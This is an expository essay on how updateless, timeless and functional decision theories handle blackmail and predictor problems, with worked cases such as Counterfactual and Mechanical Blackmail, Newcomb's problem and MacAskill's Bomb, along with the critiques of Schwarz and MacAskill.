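# Updateless and logical decision theories as a response to threats and blackmail

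## The decision theories and what each was meant to improve

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when it is uncertain what each choice will lead to. Its textbook cases are bets and insurance, where nothing in the outside world reacts to the sort of person who is choosing. A blackmailer, by contrast, has reason to consider whether a particular target would comply before he threatens to do something harmful, usually to himself as well. Since 2009, several philosophers and computer scientists have proposed decision theories with such people in mind. The best known are updateless decision theory and functional decision theory, and agents who follow them often refuse to pay where those who follow older theories pay.

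*Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, by Soares and Fallenstein (2014) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, illustrates the difficulty with a story about blackmail. The target is a rich AI agent that trades on the stock market. The blackmailer is an honest researcher who is good at predicting how such agents behave and has written a computer virus that would crash the market, costing the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and only a payment of $100 million from the agent will stop it. The researcher dislikes risk and will release the virus only if quite sure that the agent will pay.

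Suppose the researcher tells the agent that the virus is out and demands payment within 24 hours. Paying costs 100 million and refusing costs at least 150 million, so at that point paying is cheaper. But if the researcher had expected a refusal, there would have been no virus and no demand. A payer (an agent whose policy is to pay when threatened) therefore ends up 100 million poorer than a refuser, whom the researcher leaves alone.

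### Expected utility and the two standard theories

The theories in this dispute all tell the agent to maximise expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. To get the expected utility of an act, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability if the agent performs the act, and add up the results:

$$EU(a)=\sum_{o} U(o)\,P(o \text{ if } a)$$

If we measure utility in dollars, a bet on a fair coin that wins ten dollars on heads and loses four on tails has an expected utility of three.

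The difficulty comes from an ambiguity in the word "if", which Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* illustrates with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is nearly certain, because Kennedy died of gunshot wounds. But "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is doubtful. To judge the second sentence, we keep history as it was up to Oswald's decision, change the decision, and work out what would have followed.

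Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the kind of "if" that goes with news. The agent asks what she would expect on learning that she had performed the act, and picks the act that would be the best news. If people who floss live longer, flossing is good news about her health, whether or not the floss does anything. Causal decision theory (CDT) looks only at effects, so that on CDT the floss has to do something. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, puts it this way: list the hypotheses *K* about how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does, and choose the act *A* with the highest value of

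$$\sum_{K} P(K)\,u(A,K)$$

The weights *P(K)* stay the same whichever act she is considering, so an act is not rated higher merely because it is evidence of something good that it did not cause.

In both CDT and EDT, the agent decides after updating. Updating means replacing her prior, the probabilities she held before an observation, with probabilities conditional on what she observed. For example, if an urn holds five red and five white balls, the prior probability that the second ball drawn will be red is 1/2. Once she has seen a red ball drawn first, the probability is 4/9. In the blackmail story, the observation is the message. After updating on it, she no longer counts the possibilities in which no virus exists, so she compares losing 100 million by paying with losing 150 million by refusing. Both theories therefore recommend paying.

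### What a predictor does

The researcher in the story is a predictor, a party who forecasts the agent's choice, perfectly or with errors, and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, published by Robert Nozick in 1969. An agent can take both of two boxes or only the opaque one. The transparent box holds a thousand dollars, and the opaque box holds either a million or nothing. A predictor with a record of 99 per cent accuracy put the million in the opaque box only if she forecast that the agent would take that box alone. An agent who follows EDT takes only the opaque box, because the expected payoff is 990,000 dollars given that choice and 11,000 given the choice to take both. An agent who follows CDT takes both, because the contents are already settled and taking both brings a thousand dollars more whatever the opaque box holds. Since the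 predictor is usually right, agents who follow CDT usually leave with a thousand dollars, while those who follow EDT usually leave with a million.

The smoking lesion problem, however, counts against EDT. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99 per cent of them a fatal cancer, compared with 1 per cent of people without the lesion. Smoking is worth a thousand dollars to the agent, and escaping cancer is worth a million. If she follows EDT, she abstains because smoking would be bad news about her arteries, even though abstaining does nothing to prevent cancer. David Lewis called this managing the news. If she follows CDT, she smokes, which nearly everyone in the debate considers right.

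The two problems have much the same structure. In each, a background fact that the agent cannot now physically affect determines whether she gets the million, and she chooses whether to take a sure thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish them by asking what a follower of CDT would want to precommit to. To precommit is to bind oneself to an act in advance, as when a rich family gives a lawyer sole control of its money with orders never to pay a ransom. Before the predictor makes her forecast, the CDT agent would gladly bind herself to taking one box, because doing so causes the million to be there. She would not bind herself to refrain from smoking, since her future conduct has no effect on whether she has the lesion.

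The same gap appears in the blackmail case. Soares and Fallenstein point out that, under CDT, the agent should pay, but anyone designing an agent for that situation should design one that refuses. The designer is choosing a policy, a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make ("refuse if the message comes, otherwise carry on trading"). The newer theories all start from the idea that an agent should do what she would have precommitted to do, even if she never had the chance to precommit.

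Many causal decision theorists accept that one-boxers usually end up richer in Newcomb's problem but deny that this makes one-boxing rational. They say the predictor rewards irrationality, and that one can invent a problem that rewards any foolish habit. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that such problems can be invented, and give the example of a predictor who enriches only people who choose the option that comes first in the alphabet. They reply that Newcomb's predictor responds only to which decision the agent makes, not to how she reaches it, and that anybody can take one box. This seems to answer the charge of unfairness, but it doesn't settle whether an agent's final wealth measures her rationality. Schwarz, who takes the causal side in *On Functional Decision Theory*, grants that most one-boxers end up with a million and most two-boxers with a thousand, but still holds that the two-boxers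 chose rationally. Comparing payoffs will not persuade someone with that view. The proposals below are for readers who think the refuser in the blackmail story is doing something right and want a theory that supports refusing.

### From Gauthier to functional decision theory

The idea of choosing among policies predates the internet discussions that popularized it. Soares and Fallenstein trace it to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued in *Assure and Threaten* (1994) that a rational agent settles on a plan as a whole and then acts as the plan requires. Most of the later development took place on LessWrong, a discussion forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in February 2009. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov posted a problem called counterfactual mugging there on 19 March 2009.

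A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, he asks the agent for 100 dollars. On heads, he gives her 10,000 dollars if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. Suppose the coin lands tails. An agent who updates on this sees that paying would lose her 100 dollars and gain her nothing. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying had an expected value of half of 10,000 minus half of 100, or 4,950 dollars. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that followers of CDT and EDT refuse to pay once the coin lands tails, though they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand.

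By August 2009, Yudkowsky had been mentioning his own theory, timeless decision theory (TDT), for some time without publishing it. On 13 August, Wei Dai wrote that he saw little hope of it appearing soon and posted an alternative in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Yudkowsky replied six days later with a summary of TDT, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, and published a long paper, *Timeless Decision Theory*, in 2010.

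TDT starts from an example of two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. By the usual rules for causal diagrams, if you know the full physical state of each calculator, your remaining uncertainty about one display should be independent of your uncertainty about the other. But if you learn that the Mars display reads 56,088, you also know what the Venus display reads. Yudkowsky concludes that the diagram needs an extra node for the result of the multiplication, which both displays depend on. He treats decisions the same way. The agent's decision is the result of a computation, and a good predictor works out the result of that same computation, so the agent should choose as though it were settling the result wherever it is computed. The agent therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and it smokes in the smoking lesion problem because the lesion doesn't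 compute anything.

Dai's theory, soon named updateless decision theory (UDT), accounts for the connection between an agent and its predictors in a different way. Dai models the agent as a program *S* that receives an input *X*, made up of all its memories and sense data, and returns an output. The world is a larger program that calls *S* in various places. It may also contain other programs that are logically bound to give the same answer as *S*, such as a predictor's model of the agent. *S* works out how the whole world would run if it returned each possible output on *X*, then returns the output with the best result.

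Dai argues that this procedure reproduces ordinary learning even though it never updates on *X*. If a possible world never gives *S* the input *X*, and does not depend on what *S* would return for it, then that world adds the same amount to the value of every option and does not affect the choice. For the urn with five red and five white balls, he shows that the program whose forecasts score best on average announces the share of red among the remaining balls, exactly as an updating agent would. The procedure departs from updating in counterfactual mugging. When the coin lands tails, the heads world is not the actual one, but the 10,000 dollars in it depend on what the agent does on tails, so that world still affects the choice and the agent pays.

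Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* credits Nesov and Dai jointly with inventing updateless decision theory. Nesov supplied the problem and had argued for choosing without updating. Dai turned the idea into an explicit procedure, and said he was synthesising ideas from the forum.

The 2009 version had a flaw, because it picked the best output for the one input it had received. Suppose two copies of an agent learn different numbers, 1 and 2, and win a prize only if they give different answers. Each can see that the answers should differ, but choosing its own answer in isolation does not tell it which of them should say what. Dai's revision of February 2010, UDT 1.1, optimises the whole mapping from inputs to outputs at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets it out formally. Let *f* be a possible policy, *E* a possible history of the world, and *M(f, E)*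 the probability of that history given the policy. Before looking at any input, the agent finds the policy *f\** that maximises

$$EU(f)=\sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

and on receiving *X* it returns *f\*(X)*.

Two philosophers arrived at parts of this independently. Christopher Meacham proposed a procedure similar to Dai's in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), and Wolfgang Spohn argued in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* (2012) that causal decision theorists should take one box. In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares restated the programme for academic philosophers as functional decision theory (FDT). Under FDT, an agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and chooses the output that gives the best result, counting every place where someone computes or predicts that function.

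### Two changes that are easy to run together

These theories depart from CDT and EDT in two ways, and a theory can make either change without the other. First, the agent chooses a policy using her prior instead of choosing an act after updating. Second, when she considers an alternative, she imagines her decision procedure giving a different output, with every copy and prediction of it changing to match, instead of imagining only her own body moving differently.

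MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, give a notation that keeps the two apart. Write *D* for the act, *D̃* for the rule that produces it, and "do" for setting something by intervention, so that its effects change and its causes do not. The agent then maximises

$$\text{EDT: } \mathbb{E}[U \mid D=d,\ Obs=obs]$$

$$\text{CDT: } \mathbb{E}[U \mid do(D=d),\ Obs=obs]$$

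$$\text{FDT: } \mathbb{E}[U \mid do(\tilde{D}=\tilde{d})]$$

The line for FDT replaces the act with the rule and drops the observation. The observation has to be dropped because, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, an agent who chooses among policies while still conditioning on what she has seen will generally do just what she would have done anyway. FDT also extends the intervention to everything logically tied to the rule, including a twin's behaviour in another room, though the notation does not show this change. Nobody has yet given a full account of how to work out such logical consequences.

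| Theory | Chooses a policy by the prior | Supposes a different output of the decision procedure |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, EDT | no | no |
| Policy selection (Gauthier, Meacham) | yes | no |
| TDT | no | yes |
| UDT, FDT | yes | yes |

Choosing policies instead of actions is not enough to make an agent cooperate with an identical twin in a prisoner's dilemma. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and her partner gets 0. If the twin cooperates with a fixed probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1, so a CDT agent defects. Choosing a policy doesn't change this, because there is no observation for the policy to respond to and her choice still has no physical effect on her twin. She cooperates only if she supposes that both outputs change together.

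The opposite case is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts a million dollars in the second if she predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, will take only that box. Under both CDT and EDT, an agent who sees the million takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this, so she usually leaves the second box empty. MacDermott and colleagues put the expected winnings at $11,000, compared with $990,010 for an agent committed in advance to taking only the second box. In this case, a version of CDT that chooses policies using its prior probabilities does as well as FDT, without logical suppositions.

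TDT's place in the table needs a qualification, because TDT is not quite the same as the "updateful" variant of FDT that MacDermott and colleagues define. They believe this variant is new and compare it with Spohn's proposal. An agent following it takes both transparent boxes. When a TDT agent supposes a different output, she recomputes whatever depends on it, including the prediction and therefore the contents of the box she sees. Arbital handles a rescue problem with the same structure in this way. Updating hurts a TDT agent only when she has learned something that her output does not influence, such as how a coin landed, which is why counterfactual mugging exposed the difference between TDT and updateless theories.

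All of this work aims to improve on CDT and EDT, but UDT was also meant to improve on TDT. In TDT, the agent already chooses the output of a shared computation, but she still updates first. Yudkowsky wrote in August 2009 that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of the problems TDT left open. LessWrong's *Timeless Decision Theory* describes FDT as the replacement for TDT. FDT combines UDT's policies with TDT's interventions on the output of a computation, and is not an improvement on UDT in the way that UDT is on TDT. It is hard to say whether UDT and FDT ever disagree, because neither has a complete formal definition. Dai seems to have meant UDT to be evidential, with the agent conditioning on the logical fact that her program returns a given output, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares have her intervene on that output. MacDermott and colleagues think the two intended notions of dependence coincide,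 and they classify the two theories together.

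## A threat made only to those who would pay

Soares and Fallenstein call the story of the researcher and the stock-market virus "Counterfactual Blackmail" because the threat depends on what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise.

The researcher has to be careful about whom he threatens, since the crash would cost him 150 million dollars too. If he demands 100 million and puts the chance of payment at *p*, releasing the virus is worth 100*p* − 150(1 − *p*) million to him, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.6. The researcher in the story dislikes risk, so he requires a higher probability than this risk-neutral threshold.

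### Paying once the virus is out

An agent who follows CDT pays once she has received the message. Yudkowsky and Soares write her rule as

$$\mathrm{CDT}(P,G,x)=\operatorname*{argmax}_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V\mid do(\mathrm{Act}=a),\ \mathrm{Obs}=x\big)$$

*P* stands for her probabilities, *G* for a graph of what causes what, *x* for what she has observed and *V* for the value of the outcome. "Argmax" picks the act *a* with the highest expected value. The researcher made his forecast, released the virus and sent the message before she began to choose, so she treats all of that as fixed and only compares 100 million with 150 million.

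An agent who follows EDT also pays. If the researcher never makes mistakes, the message is proof that she will pay, because he would not have sent it to a refuser. Refusing then has probability zero, and EDT as Yudkowsky and Soares define it leaves acts of probability zero out of the comparison. If he sometimes makes mistakes, refusing is possible, but it would be news of a loss of 150 million, and paying is better news.

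Several philosophers have tried to repair CDT by letting the agent reconsider once she has learned what she would otherwise have done. Soares and Fallenstein judge the results largely unsatisfactory. Reconsidering would not help here, because an agent who learns that she is about to pay still faces a live virus, and paying is still 50 million cheaper than refusing.

But she would not have chosen this conduct in advance. Soares and Fallenstein point out that if someone is about to steal the agent's source code, CDT recommends that she pay for the chance to precommit to refusing. At that stage, her commitment causally affects what the researcher will read in the code. He will predict that she would refuse, and so will not release the virus. Against a perfect predictor, she expects to lose 100 million without the commitment and nothing with it, so any price below 100 million is worth paying.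 She has to commit before the theft, because a later change to her code would not alter his copy.

Yudkowsky notes that a causal agent who had bound himself to take one box in Newcomb's problem might later wish he were free to take both. He would have no such regret about committing to refuse blackmail if the blackmailer were a perfect predictor. He would never see the virus, so he would never be in a situation where paying would have left him better off.

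An agent can do badly by being predictable in this way even if it never meets anyone who reads source code. Yudkowsky borrows an example from Edward McClennen, a philosopher who studied precommitment in the 1980s. In it, Row moves first and Column second, and each cell gives Row's payoff followed by Column's.

| | Column plays No-U | Column plays U |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays No-D | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
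| Row plays D | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column does better with U whatever Row has done. Row can predict this, so she plays D, and each of them gets 2. If Column could bind himself to No-U before Row moved, Row would play No-D, and he would get 3. Like the blackmail target, Column moves second and has an obvious best reply at that point, which Row can exploit just by knowing what he wants.

### What updating does to timeless decision theory

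TDT's recommendation is harder to determine. A TDT agent updates on the message, as a CDT agent does, but she also treats the researcher's forecast as depending on her decision. Her choice depends on how she combines the update with that dependence.

In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky has the agent use what she knows to work out what would follow if her output were different. On the usual reading of a causal diagram, she keeps what she learned from the message about background conditions (the researcher exists, has a virus and wants 100 million dollars) and recalculates whatever depends on her output. If she supposes that her output is "refuse", the forecast changes to refusal, and the researcher neither releases the virus nor sends the message. In this calculation, refusing costs nothing and paying costs 100 million dollars, so TDT recommends refusing.

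Two other statements about TDT support this reading. Yudkowsky claims that TDT succeeds in a rescue problem where CDT and EDT both fail, and there too the agent already knows the result of a forecast when she decides whether to pay. Arbital says that an updating version of TDT suits problems in which the agent's payoff depends only on what she does given the inputs she actually received. Counterfactual Blackmail fits that description for an agent who has seen the demand. This suggests that TDT can resist such blackmail, although Arbital also lists resistance to simple forms of blackmail as a feature of updateless theories, which might suggest that TDT lacks it.

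An agent gets the opposite answer if she supposes a different output but still assumes that the message arrived. MacDermott and colleagues define an updateful variant of FDT that works this way, so an agent who follows it takes both boxes when she can see the million. By analogy, she would pay the researcher, because with the virus held fixed, refusing costs 150 million and the link between her decision and his forecast no longer helps her.

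Even on the first reading, TDT looks less secure against a researcher who sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the agent is certain that she will refuse. She can then infer from the demand that he has made a mistake, which she cannot influence. If the mistake would have led him to threaten her whatever her policy was, paying is the better choice. But if she therefore expects to pay, the demand is no longer evidence of a mistake, since he would also have made it after predicting her correctly. She can now suppose that refusing would have kept the virus away, so refusing looks better again. Her decision depends on what she expected herself to do, which is a poor basis for refusing reliably.

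### Choosing the policy first

The difficulty does not arise under UDT, because the agent never updates. She evaluates policies by her prior, under which paying costs her 100 million against a perfect predictor and refusing costs nothing. She therefore adopts a policy of refusing, and would follow it even if a message did somehow come.

An agent who refuses to pay seems to ignore the most important fact in front of her. Soares and Fallenstein suggest thinking of her as unable to tell whether she is looking at a real virus or is part of the researcher's forecast of how she would respond to one. She reasons the same way in both cases, and in the forecast, her refusal prevents the virus.

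They also give a general reason for choosing policies. An agent who chooses policies can act as an updating agent would whenever that is the best policy, but an updating agent can't always follow the best policy, because after an observation she no longer counts the cases that made it worthwhile.

As with the transparent boxes, the agent only needs to choose policies here and doesn't need logical suppositions. Soares and Fallenstein observe that an updateless version of CDT also refuses in Counterfactual Blackmail, because the agent's policy is a cause of what the researcher finds in the agent's code.

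To make UDT precise, Soares and Fallenstein describe a version that searches for mathematical proofs. It receives the agent's program, a program for the whole environment and a list of outcomes from best to worst, which here are 0, −100 and −150. The procedure starts with 0 and looks for a proof that some policy leads to it. It finds no such proof for paying, because an agent that pays receives a demand, but it finds one for refusing. If the agent's program refuses, the copy that the researcher examines also refuses, and he releases nothing. The procedure then stops and returns "refuse". Soares and Fallenstein work through a variant in which the researcher has the agent's original code, but the steps are the same.

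No computer could carry out the search in general, because it would need an infallible way to tell whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein offer the search as a definition of the best policy. It also works only when a policy provably leads to a particular outcome, so it cannot deal with a researcher who is right nine times in ten. To deal with such a researcher, an agent has to weigh outcomes by their probabilities.

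### Mechanical Blackmail and the formula for FDT

In Yudkowsky and Soares's Mechanical Blackmail, the demand is smaller and the harm is larger relative to it. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both him and the agent, and he has written a program that would publish it, costing each of them a million dollars. Once started, the program automatically sends the agent a letter, and she can stop publication by wiring him $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer predicts her perfectly and starts the program only if he predicts that she would pay on receiving the letter. Because he cannot stop the program once it starts, she cannot hope that he will back down if she refuses.

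Agents who follow CDT and EDT pay, because 1,000 dollars is less than a million, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that both would pay for a binding commitment to refuse. An agent who follows FDT refuses without a commitment. Her rule is

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=\operatorname*{argmax}_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V\mid do(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a)\big)$$

The agent intervenes not on Act but on a variable that represents FDT's output for her beliefs, graph and observation. The underlining marks the variable's name, not its value, so she can reason about the output before she knows it. The graph *G* must show both causal relations and what depends on the outputs of functions.

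The FDT calculation does not condition on Obs = *x*. The observation appears only in the name of the variable on which the agent intervenes. When a CDT agent receives a letter, she updates her probabilities and then considers only scenarios in which the program is running. An FDT agent who receives a letter keeps the same probabilities in her calculation but intervenes on a different variable.

In Mechanical Blackmail, her graph has one variable, FDT(letter), for her output given a letter and another, FDT(none), for her output given no letter. The blackmailer predicts FDT(letter) and uses that prediction to decide whether to start the program. FDT(letter) controls her act if he starts it; otherwise FDT(none) does, and she carries on as usual.

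Suppose she is holding the letter. She intervenes on FDT(letter), trying each value in turn:

- If FDT(letter) is "pay", the blackmailer predicts payment and starts the program. She receives the letter, pays, and loses 1,000 dollars.
- If FDT(letter) is "refuse", the blackmailer predicts refusal and leaves the program alone. FDT(none) controls her act, and she loses nothing.

The second is better, so she refuses. If no letter had come, she would have intervened on FDT(none), which doesn't affect what the blackmailer does. Her observation therefore still matters, because it determines which output she intervenes on.

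Under the formula, she chooses a single output, whereas under UDT she chooses a whole policy. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version of FDT that also chooses policies, and that as far as they can tell the difference matters only in some multi-agent problems. In this blackmail case, both versions give the same answer.

An FDT agent holding the letter evaluates her options by imagining that it never came, which may seem strange. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT requires an equally strange supposition, because a CDT agent who imagines refusing after receiving the letter is imagining that a perfect predictor got her wrong. Neither scenario could occur, since the predictor is always right about the CDT agent and what the FDT agent sees is always consistent with what she does. They add that even a CDT agent whose behaviour is fully determined by physics, and who can therefore perform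 only one act, has to compare that act with others she will not perform.

This reply deals with the charge that FDT agents are deluded about their power over the past, but it doesn't settle which impossible scenario to use. Yudkowsky and Soares choose one by looking at which agents end up richer. Their formula also takes the graph as given. This causes no trouble in Mechanical Blackmail, where we are told that the blackmailer's decision depends on what the target would do. A real target would have to judge how far this was true of her own blackmailer.

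### When the forecast can be wrong

Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who wrongly predicts payment with probability 0.0009. A payer still always receives the letter and loses 1,000 dollars. A refuser receives it 0.09 per cent of the time and loses a million dollars when she does, for an average loss of 900 dollars, so FDT recommends refusing. They then say that the agent would pay if the chance of error were 0.011 per cent. That must be a slip, because refusers would then lose only 110 dollars on average. At 0.11 per cent, they would lose 1,100 dollars on average, so paying would be better.

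Neither they nor Soares and Fallenstein state a general rule, but a little arithmetic supplies one. Let *D* be the demand and *H* the harm that follows a refusal. Let *r* be the chance that the blackmailer threatens a payer, and *q* the chance that he threatens a refuser. A payer loses *rD* on average and a refuser loses *qH*. Refusing is therefore the better policy when

$$qH<rD,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{q}{r}<\frac{D}{H}$$

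The left side of the second inequality measures how well the blackmailer tells the two kinds of agent apart. It is zero if he never threatens refusers and one if he threatens both kinds equally often. The right side is the payment as a share of the harm. The smaller the payment he demands, the more reliably he must spare refusers for refusing to be the better choice.

In Counterfactual Blackmail, *D/H* is 100/150, or 2/3. If the researcher threatens 90 per cent of payers and 10 per cent of refusers, *q/r* is 1/9, well below *D/H*. Payers then lose 90 million dollars on average and refusers lose 15 million. With *r* still at 0.9, he would have to threaten 60 per cent of refusers for the two policies to cost the same. In Mechanical Blackmail, *D/H* is only 1/1,000, so payers lose less on average than refusers at the same accuracy.

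| Case | *r* | *q* | Payer's average loss | Refuser's average loss | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Blackmail, perfect predictor | 1 | 0 | $100 million | 0 | refuse |
| Counterfactual Blackmail, fallible predictor | 0.9 | 0.1 | $90 million | $15 million | refuse |
| Mechanical Blackmail, 0.09% error | 1 | 0.0009 | $1,000 | $900 | refuse |
| Mechanical Blackmail, 0.11% error | 1 | 0.0011 | $1,000 | $1,100 | pay |
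| Mechanical Blackmail, fallible predictor | 0.9 | 0.1 | $900 | $100,000 | pay |

An agent who follows UDT or FDT will sometimes pay a blackmailer. She pays $1,000 to avoid losing $1 million if refusing would do too little to make the threat less likely.

A blackmailer as inaccurate as the one in the last row, however, should expect to lose money by making threats. If half of his possible targets are payers, nine in ten of his threats reach payers and bring him 1,000 dollars each. The tenth reaches a refuser and costs him a million dollars, so he loses about 99,000 dollars per threat on average. To come out ahead, he would need to be more than 99.9 per cent sure of payment each time. Because the possible loss is so much larger than the payment, threatening is dangerous for him just as refusing is dangerous for the target, as long as the harm falls on both of them and he knows how often he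 is wrong. The target has most reason to pay when the blackmailer overrates his own accuracy or does not much mind the harm to himself.

The threshold also depends on figures that a target might not know. The crash in Counterfactual Blackmail costs *at least* 150 million. If it cost a billion, *D/H* would be 1/10, and the researcher who threatens 90 per cent of payers and 10 per cent of refusers would be just inaccurate enough to make paying the better policy. Payers would lose 90 million on average, and refusers 100 million. The rule also assumes that utility is proportional to money and that the agent faces the blackmailer once. The values of *r* and *q* must reflect how her policy affects the blackmailer's decision. If refusers receive fewer threats only because they tend to be poor, a rich agent gains no protection by becoming a refuser.

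A CDT agent accepts the same arithmetic if she does it before the researcher reads her code. Being a payer will cost her 90 million on average and being a refuser 15 million, so she would pay up to 75 million to bind herself to refusing.

If the researcher is fallible, some refusers receive the message. One in ten of them loses 150 million dollars to the virus, when paying 100 million would have stopped it. FDT recommends refusing even after receiving the message, though the refuser then knows that the researcher has predicted her wrongly. Schwarz objects that someone in her position should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that she would not wish to switch to CDT even then, because blackmailers more often threaten agents who would make that switch.

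## A cheap demand that arrives despite a policy of refusing

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, which grew out of his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Schwarz objects to FDT with a case of blackmail. An agent has committed an indiscretion that would ruin her if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of one dollar. Schwarz assumes that the blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting how people react but not infallible, so a follower of FDT could still receive the demand. He also assumes that the agent is rationally certain she will never be in a similar situation again. Otherwise, even a CDT agent might refuse, because paying could encourage other blackmailers.

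Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay. An FDT agent would refuse because blackmailers seldom threaten people who refuse, but Schwarz cannot see how that matters to someone who has already received the demand. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," he writes. He admits this isn't much of an objection. He finds refusing insane, while Yudkowsky and Soares find paying irrational, and neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

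### When an updateless agent pays the dollar

The two sides disagree about fewer cases than this suggests. Refusing is the better policy only when *q/r* (how often the blackmailer threatens refusers relative to payers) is less than *D/H* (the demand as a share of the harm). If the demand is one dollar and we value ruin at a million dollars, *D/H* is one-millionth. Suppose the blackmailer threatens every payer and, by mistake, one refuser in a thousand. Even with such accurate forecasting, refusers lose 1,000 dollars on average and payers lose one, so an agent who follows UDT or FDT pays.

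A reader called James pointed out under Schwarz's post in October 2022 that FDT recommends paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. Schwarz agreed that it may, depending on how fallible the blackmailer is, but replied that FDT could still recommend refusing to pay a highly reliable but imperfect one. Schwarz is right, as the last row shows.

| Chance that he threatens a refuser | Payer's average loss | Refuser's average loss | UDT and FDT | CDT and EDT |
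|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 | $1,000 | pay | pay |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 | $1 | indifferent | pay |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | $1 | $0.10 | refuse | pay |

With an error rate of one in ten million, ten million people whose policy is to pay lose ten million dollars in total. If their policy is to refuse, one of them is ruined and the rest lose nothing. The dispute is about what that one person should do.

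The theories also disagree about how much to pay. If a blackmailer threatens one refuser in a thousand, an FDT agent pays any demand below 1,000 dollars and refuses anything higher. A CDT agent pays any demand below a million, and the blackmailer's accuracy makes no difference to her once she has received the demand. Both agents pay a one-dollar demand, but the FDT agent does so only because the blackmailer threatens refusers by mistake often enough that a policy of refusing would cost her more on average than a policy of paying.

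In practice, an agent would rarely be sure enough of the error rate to refuse. If she doesn't know the rate, she should use its average under her prior. Suppose she is 99 per cent confident that the blackmailer errs once in ten million times and gives a 1 per cent chance that he errs once in a thousand. Refusing then costs her about ten dollars on average, nearly all of it from the higher error rate, so she should pay. When the demand arrives, it is evidence that his error rate is the higher one, but an updateless agent has already allowed for this in her average and doesn't count it again.

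On the other hand, a blackmailer who would lose a million dollars himself has the same reason for caution as the one in Mechanical Blackmail. If half of his possible targets are payers, his threats make money only when *q/r* is below one-millionth, which is also when refusing is the better policy. So the case in the last row is what we would expect from a careful blackmailer with that much to lose. A blackmailer with little to lose can tolerate more mistakes, and FDT recommends paying him.

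### Refusing when the demand is real

The refuser in the last row knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake about her. Refusing still rates highly under FDT, because in nearly every scenario where she is disposed to refuse, no demand comes. In his referee's report, Schwarz complains that this evaluates an act by situations in which nobody performs it. He points out that she could refuse only if she had been threatened. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares should describe their theory as a view about what would happen if FDT recommended refusing, rather than about what would happen if she refused.

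Some defenders reply, much as Soares and Fallenstein do, that the person receiving the demand may exist only in the blackmailer's forecast, and probably does if she refuses. Schwarz answered in May 2020 that he is sure he is the real version of himself and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He roughly understood the suggestion but found no argument that it was relevant to rational choice. The suggestion explains how a refuser could see her refusal as useful, but it doesn't help someone who is certain that the demand is real, as Schwarz's agent may well be.

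*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) gives an extreme case of that certainty. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs her 100 dollars. A long-dead predictor, with an error rate of one in a trillion trillion, simulated her and put a bomb in Left only if the simulation chose Right. The predictor left a note explaining that it predicted she would take Right and therefore put the bomb in Left.

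FDT recommends Left. If the agent's decision procedure returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too, and she would almost certainly have found an empty box and saved 100 dollars. The arithmetic is the same as for the dollar. A policy of taking Left kills her once in a trillion trillion times, while taking Right costs her 100 dollars nearly every time. Left is better unless she values her life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

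MacAskill thinks this breaks Guaranteed Payoffs, his name for the principle that if you know what state the world is in and what each option will bring you, you should take the option that brings you most. He thinks any decision theory should respect it. In reply to the possible objection that nobody is ever completely certain of such things, he says a version with near-certainty would do just as well. Refusing blackmail may also look sensible partly because the refuser stands up to someone who hoped to gain from her. Bomb removes that consideration, since the predictor is dead and wants nothing.

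Abram Demski, who works on these theories, replied under MacAskill's critique that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, which he called its construction. Bomb has one, because MacAskill tells us how often the predictor fails. Demski would judge agents by how they do across all the outcomes possible under that construction, including the overwhelmingly likely one in which someone disposed to take Left finds it empty. Taking Left is optimal by that standard. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) likewise attributes much of the criticism to overlooking the link between agent and predictor, which both depend on the agent's decision procedure.

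Demski's reply shows that UDT is consistent. I doubt it would persuade someone who is looking at the bomb, because she wants to know why she should still care about outcomes she can see are ruled out.

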